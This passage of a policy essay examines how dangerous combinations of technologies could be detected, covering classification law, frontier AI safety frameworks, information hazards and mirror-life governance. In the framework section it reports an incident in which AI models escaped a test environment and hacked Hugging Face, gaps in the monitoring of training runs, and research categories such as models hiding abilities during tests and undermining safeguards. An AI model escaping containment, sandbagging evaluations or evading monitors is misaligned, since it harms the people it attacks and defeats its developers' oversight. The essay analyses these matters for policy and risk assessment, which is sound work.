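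If moderate effects count as successes, 11 of the 15 topics (73%) were worth raising. With so few topics, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 45% to 92%. If only the five widely important topics count, the rate is 33%. Either rate is far higher than the patent-based monitor's would be on all pairs and triples, but the comparison is biased in the experts' favor because they chose 15 topics that already seemed promising, and members of the same group later judged the results.

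The review also measured only precision, so it can't show how many important developments the experts left out. Those omissions matter most for a safety monitor. Estimating recall would require listing the developments that became important over the decade, without looking at the scan, and then counting how many of them the scan had included.

The Spiez conferences would make a good test. Their reports go back to 2014, so independent judges could check what became of the early topics and which later concerns the reports missed. The judges should score specific combinations separately from general trends. A report that mentioned "AI in chemistry" in 2016 would deserve some credit, but much less than one that had pointed to the combination of toxicity data and molecule-design software.

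### The rule written for combinations

US secrecy law is unusual in addressing combinations directly. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526 covers compilations of unclassified items that are sensitive only when combined.

Other parts of the order limit the provision's use in science. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and basic research is exempt unless it clearly relates to national security. They could not use the provision to classify papers that several universities had already published. But they might be able to classify a government analyst's report explaining what those papers made possible together. The provision therefore lets the government hide a dangerous combination that somebody has already recognised, but it doesn't require anyone to look for others.

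Critics object that officials can use this reasoning to withhold almost anything. Twenty harmless documents can form 1,048,555 groups of two or more. Someone who requests one of them can't show that every group it belongs to is harmless, especially without knowing what else a hostile reader might have. The legal scholar David Pozen argued in 2005 that claims based on this reasoning are very hard to disprove and that US courts had been too willing to accept them.

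The wording of section 1.7(e) offers some protection, because it requires an additional association or relationship that the items don't reveal separately. If judges required officials to specify that association in private, officials could no longer rely on a vague suggestion that the items might reveal something together. A similar rule would help in overseeing research, by requiring anyone who wanted to restrict a harmless project because of a possible combination to name the other components and explain what they would make possible together.

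### Official searches of papers and patents

Some governments already search technical documents for sensitive content. The US patent office screens applications for possible secrecy orders, and staff of the Swiss defence procurement agency have helped test language models on research papers and patents.

TIM Dual-Use, a tool built by the European Commission's research centre, is closer to the kind of monitor considered here. It searches scientific papers, patents and EU-funded projects for technologies on the EU's export control list, and helps officials see which organisations work on a controlled technology and who their partners are. An organisation that began to appear under several of the list's headings might be worth a closer look, and a reviewer reading a single grant application could not see that pattern.

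But the tool's searches start from the control list, so they are best at finding new work on technologies that officials already worry about. The components of a dangerous combination may not be on the list because each looks harmless on its own, which is also why each would pass a dual-use review. Officials could get around this by having such a tool search for the missing prerequisites of a capability they fear, including the harmless ones.

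## Do AI developers' risk assessments look for combinations?

Leading AI developers test their most capable models for dangers before release, but mostly one model at a time and against a short list of known risks. Their published rules cover some combinations of skills within a single model, and some uses of a model with tools. The rules focus much less on dangers that would need one company's model, another company's tool and a third group's research.

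A single AI model can help with chemistry, software and immunology, so it might supply the missing part of many different combinations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published rules for managing severe risks. These rules, often called frontier safety frameworks, commonly include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the company took new precautions.

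### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI had looked for the smallest set of tripwires that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It admitted that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", so it promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns", partly by following new research and watching for misuse. By watching for misuse, OpenAI can find a dangerous combination only after someone has tried it. It could find one earlier by following research, but only if the people doing so read well beyond AI.

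OpenAI also expected the four categories to interact, and had separated them partly for convenience. But it rated each category separately and had no ratings for the 11 possible combinations of two or more. A model could go on sale if every rating was medium or lower after safeguards. Suppose a model was rated medium for both persuasion and cybersecurity, and the two skills together allowed an attack that neither allowed alone. The model would pass unless a tester raised one rating because of the other.

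A revision in April 2025 replaced the separate search for unknown unknowns with a more general "holistic risk assessment". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. It is plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. It is measurable, meaning that tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
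3. It is severe, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. It is net new, meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people would feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to prevent it from following.

The first two criteria exclude vague fears, which is reasonable for a company that has to decide what to test, but they also exclude any combination that nobody has recognised, because no one can describe its causal path. Even a recognised combination may fail the second criterion while a component is missing, since testers can't measure how well a model works with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

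OpenAI puts some capabilities that fall short of the criteria into "research categories", which it studies without tracking them as closely. In 2025 there were five:

- acting autonomously over long periods
- hiding abilities during tests
- surviving and replicating without human help
- undermining safeguards
- helping with nuclear or radiological threats

OpenAI says some of these "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could weaken the safeguards against other risks, which is a good description of a component in a dangerous combination.

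The 2025 framework even has a rule about combinations. If a model can act autonomously over long periods and also has a High or Critical capability in a tracked category, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, which means a model acting against its developers' intentions. The reason, according to the entry on cybersecurity, is that a model with both hacking skill and autonomy might get around the isolated test environments and monitoring that OpenAI uses to manage all its other risks. The rule shows that developers can write rules about combinations they have already thought of, though in this case both capabilities belong to the same model.

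A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, receives periodic reviews of the research categories and can recommend changes. In 2023 the company gave much of the groundwork, including forecasting, to a dedicated preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains.

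### Test results as a lower bound

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, is lower than the 2025 framework's. But it defines the risks it covers as "foreseeable and material", so it does little to address dangerous combinations that nobody has foreseen.

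OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what people may eventually do with a model, because they may later build better software around it or find better ways to draw out its skills. In an invented example, a harmful task has ten steps, and a model has an independent 80% chance of completing each. It completes the whole task about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If someone then releases a tool that raises the chance for each step to 95%, the same model completes the task about 60% of the time. A company that tested the model before the tool's release would have found it well below a threshold of 50%.

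A lower bound on a model's capability can't rule out a danger unless the tester also knows how far the true capability might exceed it. OpenAI uses some tests to establish that a model hasn't reached a threshold, so it has to add a safety margin for tools that don't exist yet. It says it includes margins, and that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. The right margin depends on what other people are building, which the model's test scores don't measure.

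OpenAI's tiers for CBRN risk also have a gap in the middle. The examples range from a model that gathers public information "within distinct domains", in the lowest tier, to one that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, in the highest. None of them mentions joining scattered facts across domains, which SciHazard counts when it rates how much an AI answer adds to public knowledge. A model could get much better at this without matching any example until it produced a new threat.

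OpenAI defines the highest tier by outcome, so unlike a list of known agents, it covers any new threat of that severity, whatever the components. Testers can therefore act on a combination they didn't predict, but only if they find it.

### How a new risk gets onto the other lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four capability thresholds. Two concern known and novel chemical or biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns AI that automates research. To add a fifth, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would propose a change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This procedure doesn't cover how any of them would learn of a new risk.

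However, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one must give the criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. Outsiders can then argue that the criteria leave something out. When Anthropic commissions an external review, the reviewers judge whether the report has enough information to assess "the identified risks". The policy doesn't ask them to look for missing risks, though they could raise one as a disagreement.

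Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's threat modelling for misalignment is sufficient, but acknowledges as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A developer making a similar claim about misuse would have to defend the list of known pathways, including those that depend on other people's tools.

Two of Anthropic's thresholds are broad enough to include combinations that nobody has named. The automated research threshold covers AI that could dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests this only in AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess. It also reasons that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats,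 which would make AI research a shared cause that can complete several prerequisites at once.

Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying pathways to novel chemical and biological weapons, recommend ways to detect them early and share this work with policymakers. This is probably the plan in these frameworks that comes closest to tracking missing prerequisites, because a pathway can include components that no AI model provides.

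Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains more clearly how the list can grow. Staff consider a wide range of risks, drawing on internal classifications, their own expertise and outside research, and keep assessing whether other areas belong on the list. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think it has become inadequate, and may then change the risk areas. Version 3.1, from April, was still the latest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in late July. A yearly review is slow compared with AI progress, since METR's time horizon would grow about tenfold in a year at its recent rate.

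Google DeepMind sets its main thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defining each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause it. This closely resembles Spera's minimal unsafe set, except that the model has to supply every capability itself. A model with two of the three capabilities a path needs stays below the threshold, even if a free tool provides the third. Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches no threshold acceptable to develop and release, reasoning that it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm.

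Its testers partly correct for this by adding suitable software and computing power to assess the systems people will probably build with the model. They can therefore catch a dangerous combination of the model and a tool they expect, but may miss one that involves a tool from an unrelated field.

| Framework | Risks on the list | How a new risk can join it | Combinations it considers |
|---|---|---|---|
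| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | General risk assessment, then five criteria | Autonomy with a High or Critical capability in the same model |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | General risk assessment, with advice from outside experts and governments | Tools and later improvements, by treating tests as a lower bound |
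| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | Proposal by two officers and approval by the board | Pathways to novel weapons, which may include outside components |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Continuing assessment, with a review at least once a year | Tools that testers expect people to add |

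### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers unlisted risks in more detail than most company frameworks do.

Under Measure 2.1, a developer must always assess four risks, the same four that OpenAI adopted in May 2026. It must also make a wider list of risks its model could create and decide which are systemic, or serious enough to affect society on a large scale. Sources for this list include incidents, near misses, information about similar models, and evidence from outside the model.

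Measure 3.1 gives examples of outside evidence, such as literature reviews, expert panels and market analyses that cover other companies' models. Its examples also include forecasts of general trends, such as growth in computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. These forecasts could show that models will soon be stronger or cheaper, but they would not help much to identify which model and which laboratory technique will become dangerous together. Because these are only examples, a developer could also forecast specific combinations.

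Measure 3.2 of the Code also requires open-ended testing, in which developers look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, alongside standard tests. Of the Code's requirements, this is the most likely to uncover something unforeseen. But it is part of the analysis of risks the developer has already identified, so a team could satisfy it by freely exploring a model's hacking skills without ever asking it about ecology.

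Under Measure 1.1, developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. These estimates would help anyone tracking the prerequisites for a dangerous combination, because they indicate when one component will be available. The combination itself may arrive earlier if another developer reaches the tier first, or later if a laboratory technique is still missing.

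Appendix 1.3 comes closest to addressing combinations directly. The sources of risk it lists include a model's access to tools, including other AI models, and its interactions with other AI systems. A developer that takes the appendix seriously should therefore ask what its model could do alongside someone else's. But these are among dozens of sources to consider, and the Code lets the developer decide how much to test them.

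The companies' own frameworks did poorly on unknown risks when outsiders graded them. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They found three gaps in nearly every framework, including a failure to identify unknown risks systematically. Even a company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have scored only 52%. The grades apply to published documents, so a company would get no credit for searching hard in private. The grades also predate the 2026 frameworks discussed above.

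### Dangers that no single model contains

Under all these rules, developers assess individual models. Google DeepMind treats versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run, and it tests again when a new version is materially more capable. But a dangerous combination might consist of a published training method, a laboratory tool and another company's model. If the tool came out a month after the tests, the rule on new versions would not require another test, because no version of the model would have changed.

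Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models together even when each model is safe on its own.

Google DeepMind recognises that abilities can come from a larger system. It expects AI to accelerate AI research through "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It therefore argues against the most expensive security for the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief who stole only the weights would gain less. The same observation is a reason to test the whole system.

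Developers consider one another's models mostly to judge how much risk their own release would add, rather than to look for dangerous combinations. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether another public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. Anthropic has a similar procedure for comparing itself with competitors. This reasoning is sound when the other model is a substitute, but it fails when the other model supplies a different ability that could be combined with the new model's.

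Suppose an attack needs two abilities, A and B, and a company is about to release a model that provides only A.

| Abilities already public | What attackers have before the release | What they have after it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | A |
| A | A | A |
| B | B | A and B, enough for the attack |

In the second row, the new model adds nothing, and the company would correctly conclude this from the usual comparison. In the third, the new model completes the attack, but the company's tests would give the same result in all three cases. The company could identify both situations by surveying other companies' models, if its staff also checked what those models could do that their own could not.

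A basic check would take little work compared with searching patents. If each of the twelve companies on METR's list had one leading model, there would be 66 pairs, and a company releasing a new model would have to test it with only 11 others. Companies have several models each, and tools and research findings matter too, so the full number of combinations is far larger. But a company could start with a known path to severe harm, note which steps its model fails, and check whether any public model or tool performs them.

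Developers have good reasons to assess risk mainly model by model. They control their own models and can test them before release, and regulators know whom to hold responsible. A single general model may also contain several components that once belonged to different experts, so as models improve, ordinary tests could cover more combinations. The tests still have to include the right task, though, and no company can fully test its model in combination with a competitor's unreleased model or a technique that a university will publish next year.

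An existing requirement could help with that last problem. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. Those conditions could include the appearance of specific missing components, such as a tool that would let the model complete a step it now fails. The company would then know which outside developments should prompt it to retest the model.

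### Had the frameworks named the dangers of 2026?

Events this year provided two rough tests. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first it had placed at that level.

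OpenAI's 2023 framework had a similar Critical threshold for this capability, more than two and a half years before Astra approached it. The 2025 version required the company to halt further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. In this case, a list of known dangers worked much as intended, at least in helping OpenAI know what to look for.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

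Astra was one reason, and another was a separate incident in which OpenAI models got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The 2025 framework had warned of this kind of danger, saying that hacking skill and autonomy together might let a model bypass its restrictions. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run, in training or otherwise, in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

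OpenAI had therefore thought of the combination but had not fully prepared for it. It concluded that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with safeguards throughout training. That correction is useful because a model can become dangerous while its developers are still building it. But the new safeguards concern what OpenAI's own models do, so they would not reveal a harmful combination of its models with someone else's research.

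The second test came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

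Here the frameworks are much less specific. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern flaws in computer systems and new strategies for attack. A mathematical weakness in encryption could be part of such a strategy, but the thresholds don't mention it. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is broad enough to cover any ability that greatly assists high-impact attacks, but it doesn't mention this one either. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, although the company deals with some legal requirements in separate documents. The policy's threshold for automated research might eventually apply, but cryptography isn't among its examples.

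Both companies test what their models can do in cryptography before release. This goes beyond their written lists, so the lists alone understate what the companies look for. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave a public sign that such testing was worthwhile. It reported that the company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, but anyone tracking AI's progress in breaking codes would have had more than four months' notice before the December statement.

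The public record doesn't show whether the December discovery was another dangerous combination like the RSA-896 record, in which AI agents joined existing software and chips. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The models may have combined known mathematical techniques, found a new one, or searched more thoroughly than people had.

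## Who should see a warning, and what should follow it?

A ranked list of dangerous combinations would help officials prevent them, but it would also help anyone who wanted to build them. Whoever runs a monitor therefore has to decide who may read its results.

### Why the list is itself dangerous

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the ways true information can lead to harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something people could already have found, which saves a malicious reader the search. Bostrom did not lay down a rule for what to publish.

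A warning about a combination may contain no secret data, since the components look harmless and scientists have often published them. The hazard comes mostly from the idea of combining them and the attention that a high ranking brings, so removing technical details makes the warning only a little safer.

The list also becomes more dangerous as it improves. In the earlier example of a patent monitor, even the better program issued about 26,000 warnings for each dangerous combination it caught. An attacker who stole those warnings would have to do the same tedious reading as the officials. After the experts had finished their review, only one or two combinations would remain, and an attacker could read about those in an afternoon. The experts' conclusions therefore need much more protection than the program's raw output, though this difference will shrink as AI models get better at doing the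 reading.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience warns that policymakers who try to fill every gap in knowledge about mirror life may speed up the threat they hope to prevent. It has published a list of questions that it considers safe to study. Other fields could do the same, since such a list shows researchers what would help without spelling out what to avoid.

### Publish, brief a few, or tell the researchers

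Someone who holds a credible warning has three main choices.

| Choice | Who could act on it | Who could misuse it | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Funders, governments and scientists everywhere | Anyone | A necessary component is still years away, or the idea is already public |
| Brief a few officials and experts | People with power over money, exports or security | The recipients and anyone they tell | Attackers could act quickly, and defences take time to prepare |
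| Tell only the researchers concerned | People who can stop or redirect the work | Those researchers and their colleagues | A few laboratories hold a component that nobody else has |

Who should see a warning depends heavily on how much is still missing. If a necessary component is ten years away, a malicious reader can do little with the warning, while a funder can do a lot. If all the components are already on sale, an attacker may need only weeks to act on it, while a government may need a year to respond.

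Telling only the researchers is the most discreet choice, but it works only if the person giving the warning knows who they all are. Warning two groups whose work is dangerous in combination also has a drawback, because they may never have heard of each other and the warning would introduce them.

Briefing only a few people delays disclosure, though perhaps not for long. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance a year of disclosing the warning, whether by accident or because they judge it harmless. With five people, the chance that it gets out within a year is about 5%. With 38, the number of scientists who signed the mirror-life warning, the chance is about 32% within a year and 85% within five years. Officials may also respond to a secret briefing by pursuing the capability themselves, as several governments did after physicists told them about fission in 1939.

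Someone who knows of a danger can also announce that it exists but withhold the details, as Anthropic and OpenAI did this December with the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. This works well when the details are the hazard, but poorly for many combinations, because naming the two fields already gives away most of the idea.

### How the mirror-life scientists went public

The scientists who warned about mirror life first discussed it in a small group, then brought in more people. Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times that Open Philanthropy brought together researchers working on mirror cells, immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists to discuss Kevin Esvelt's concerns. Jonathan Jones, a plant biologist in the group, said the discussion felt at first like science fiction.

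The private stage had advantages besides secrecy. If the group had found a fatal flaw in the argument, it could have dropped the matter without alarming anyone or damaging a useful field. The private stage also gave the people with most to lose from the conclusion time to examine it, and Adamala and her colleagues decided to abandon their own work on mirror cells. A draft of the warning is marked "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation" on every page, though that may reflect a journal's rules as much as fear of misuse.

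Private briefings alone could not have reached every future funder, because nobody could have identified them all. Publication also revealed little new, since the idea of mirror bacteria and the goal of making them had long been public. It did draw more attention to them, and two signatories acknowledged in Think Global Health that an extremist group might pursue mirror bacteria.

Such a group could not have done much with the warning in 2024. The scientists behind it estimated, in slides posted by the US National Academies, that mirror bacteria were 15 to 30 years away by default, and more than ten years away even with an effort costing $500 million to $1 billion. The case for publishing was therefore unusually strong. It would be much weaker for a combination of cheap components that people can already buy.

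The discussions were inexpensive by comparison. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* (2024) lists a $30,000 grant towards them. This covered only part of the cost, but the 2019 grant to build mirror cells was more than 100 times as large.

### Stopping points agreed in advance

A decision point is a step, agreed in advance, at which research stops until someone has reassessed the risks. It gives people who receive a warning an alternative to banning a field or letting it continue unchecked. Evans and colleagues call this approach "look before you leap" and base it partly on a plan that a National Academies committee proposed in 2016 for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Researchers would begin with contained trials, move to field trials and then monitor the results, and could stop at any stage.

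For mirror life, Evans and colleagues imagine a slope with basic biochemistry at the top and the release of a mirror bacterium at the bottom. They propose five places for a barrier:

| Where research would stop | Reason to stop there | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before making an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Anyone trying to make a mirror ribosome would start with this | It would hold back research on proteins and drugs that has nothing to do with mirror life |
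| Before making a mirror ribosome | No mirror cell could live without one | It would delay a promising way to make mirror drugs |
| Before enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or wall | Without an enclosure there is no cell | It is close to the bottom, and scientists and companies may already have invested in going further |
| Before making a mirror cell that can reproduce in the laboratory | People widely recognise self-replication as dangerous | Few scientists would do all the work to get there if they could not continue |
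| Before making a mirror cell that can survive outside the laboratory | The feared harm comes from growth in the wild | A careless or malicious person could easily undo the restriction |

They judge a barrier by whether everyone can tell which side a project is on, whether the line means something morally, and whether it lies far enough from the harm. One proposed rule that they say fails would have allowed gene editing only for "serious" diseases, but people who agree that sickle cell disease is serious may disagree about deafness. They also reject a limit on mixing human and animal embryos according to the animal's intelligence. It would lack moral force because intelligence is a continuous scale and nobody could justify stopping at rats instead of pigs.

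The mirror ribosome does best by these tests. Evans and colleagues decline to endorse any one line, but they suggest that making a mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step for now, partly because it would be "crystal clear" if a scientist had made one. It may not be so clear, because a first complete version might work so badly that people would dispute whether it counted. One laboratory has already made parts of one. Participants at a September 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), asked how well even a minimal ordinary ribosome would work. A usable rule would have to specify a level of performance and who measures it.

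### The comparison with gene editing

The rule against heritable gene editing is the model for a strong barrier. Doctors may change the genes in a patient's body, but not in ways that the patient's children would inherit. Evans and colleagues say the rule has held for 50 years, and most European countries have written it into law. The rule is easy to understand, and research on the permitted kind of editing has produced treatments for sickle cell disease.

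The line has not stopped everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The clear rule helped because nobody could seriously argue that he had followed it. But the punishment came after the births. A heritable edit begins with one family, whereas a single escaped mirror bacterium might be impossible to recall. The history of gene editing shows that a clear line can guide almost all scientists for decades, but that may not be enough for mirror life.

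The five barriers also suit a cell assembled from parts better than one converted step by step from a natural bacterium. The converted cell would have a membrane from the start, so a rule about enclosing mirror machinery would give no clear moment to stop. The mirror ribosome is again a better choice, because a complete mirror cell needs one however it is made.

A barrier can also become more important while everyone respects it. Take the earlier example of four independent prerequisites, each with a 20% chance a year of arriving, and suppose scientists agree not to make one of them. The chance that the other three are all in place is about 30% after five years and 71% after ten. Scientists who lifted the pause after ten years would probably be supplying the last missing component, though all four were missing when the pause began. A reassessment of the pause therefore has to cover what other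 fields have achieved in the meantime, as well as the paused research.

### What to restrict short of a mirror organism

Nearly everyone in the debate opposes making a mirror organism. They disagree about which harmless steps towards one to restrict, and how much useful research the restrictions would prevent.

In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, a draft of the warning, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues wanted to ban research intended to create mirror bacteria. They also wanted to prevent the creation of a mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins complete enough to build a cell, and to consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. In the published article, they expected "minimal impact on beneficial research".

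Evans and colleagues, two of whom signed that article, support the ban on mirror bacteria but consider the statement incomplete. Some readers might conclude that they can do anything short of making the last step trivial. Others might conclude that they should avoid any research that could one day help someone build a mirror bacterium, which could rule out most of biochemistry. The draft is more specific than this criticism suggests, because it singles out the genome and the full set of proteins. But it doesn't mention the mirror ribosome, so a chemist who wants to make one still can't tell whether that is acceptable.

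A RAND scientist replied in Issues in Science and Technology that stopping to deliberate is not enough. In other dangerous fields, society can limit the damage when someone breaks the rules, but with mirror life it might not recover. Malicious groups can't do the long, expensive foundational research themselves, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them". The scientist wants a "firebreak", meaning that everyone leaves enough of the research undone that such groups could never complete it alone. This might mean giving up useful medicine.

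This argument is right that decision points have a weakness. When legitimate scientists pass one and publish, everyone else gets past it too. At each point, scientists therefore need to ask whether it would be safe for anyone to have the result, which is a harder test than whether they can handle it safely themselves. How wide a firebreak is justified depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and researchers still disagree about how well immune systems would cope.

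In *Mirror of the unknown*, a 2025 *Nature* article, Ting Zhu objected to stopping mirror-image molecular biology now, comparing it to banning alternating current before electrification, or molecular cloning before it gave diabetics insulin. Stephen Turner, who summarised the article on his blog, lists possible benefits beyond medicine, including a calorie-free sugar, data storage in mirror DNA, and enzymes that break down plastic. Turner also cites Alexander Titus, a writer on biotechnology policy, who argues that earlier panics over recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops led to calls for bans, but the feared disasters did not happen.

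Zhu's comparisons work well for mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, but less well for an organism that can. Engineers could fix a faulty power line after an accident, but they might not be able to contain an organism that was reproducing. Titus's record of false alarms gives some reason to doubt any new one. But scientists also took precautions with recombinant DNA, and past safety is weak evidence about an organism that natural defences might fail to recognise.

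Zhu mostly agrees with Adamala's group about mirror molecules. The sharpest disagreement is over the mirror ribosome, which Zhu thinks would "drastically accelerate pharmaceutical discovery". Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one. He could accept its use in cell-free manufacturing, provided nobody ever put it into an organism or a synthetic cell. That compromise would satisfy Zhu's medical aims, but it relies on the kind of promise the firebreak is meant to make unnecessary. An estimate of how many valuable drugs need a mirror ribosome because ordinary chemistry can't produce them would help to settle whether the risk is worth taking.

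### What funders and international bodies have decided

By late 2026, many organisations had declared against making mirror organisms, but few had decided where research should stop before that.

Funders have moved fastest. Renaissance Philanthropy explained in November 2025 why it would not fund research towards creating mirror organisms. According to Ireland, several US funders have taken the same position or told synthetic biologists to avoid enabling mirror life. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, went less far and added mirror biology to its guidance on research that someone might misuse. The US government's July policy also rules out funding for creating mirror organisms. The US National Science Foundation, which once paid for the mirror-cell project, has since offered money to study how mirror DNA interacts with the machinery of ordinary cells (*Probing the Interactions of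 Mirror DNA with Cellular Machinery using Cell-Free Systems*).

International bodies have mostly given advice. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes mirror molecules as "not a focus of concern" and sees few benefits in mirror life. It reports that some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line but does not adopt that position. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggested a dedicated global forum to define red lines, and a UNESCO committee made a nonbinding call for a moratorium.

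The GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, reports a joint statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The two organisations agreed that nobody should ever create mirror organisms and called for national and international frameworks to prevent it. The British government has also promised to work on the risk, partly through international discussions. It is encouraging that American and Chinese organisations agree, but neither can bind its government.

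Advisers also disagree about how broad any rules should be. Braza, in *What is mirror life?*, wants Europe to lead an enforceable international moratorium and to use the time to develop ways of detecting mirror organisms. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel in Geneva where Gérard Escher, an adviser to that science-diplomacy foundation, preferred a few clear, narrow red lines to a sweeping global framework. At the National Academies workshop, one participant wanted unambiguous milestones at which research would stop, while another thought it was too early to choose ways of reducing the risk.

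These bodies are not fully independent of one another. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisory committee consists of 11 authors of the warning, asked for the National Academies workshop. It also provides staff support for the Carnegie Endowment working group, and two of that group's four chairs signed the warning. Someone had to organise the discussion, and the fund has invited critics, but agreement among meetings that the same people helped to arrange is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups.

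### Who has authority over a combination?

No single institution controlled the research behind mirror life, which two separate communities carried out with money from funders on three continents. A funder can refuse its own grants and a state can regulate its own laboratories, but neither can control the other lines of research.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the obvious place for a global rule, and Ireland reports that RAND's discussions have included using it to ban mirror cells. CBW Events (2026) notes that people often call the convention weak because it has no institutional structure or formal verification, but gives it much credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. The convention could strengthen the norm against a mirror weapon, but it would help much less in deciding whether a drug company may make a mirror ribosome.

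To prevent a combination, somebody has to choose which component to hold back, and everyone able to make that component then has to comply. The choice is difficult because withholding any one necessary component is enough. Chemists and cell builders would each prefer the other group to stop, so both may carry on while they wait. A sensible rule is to hold back the component that every known route needs and whose loss would do the least harm to other research. For mirror life, this favours restricting a mirror ribosome or genome rather than synthetic cells. Funders of the research that continues could help pay for alternatives in the field that stops, such as better chemical methods for making mirror drugs.

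Compliance is easier to secure while the work is expensive. If a mirror bacterium would cost at least $500 million, only governments and a few very rich organisations could pay for one, and their refusal would do much to prevent it. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects continued progress to make the work cheaper and simpler, so more people might try it. Funders will therefore have less control as the danger gets closer, and laws need to be ready before then.

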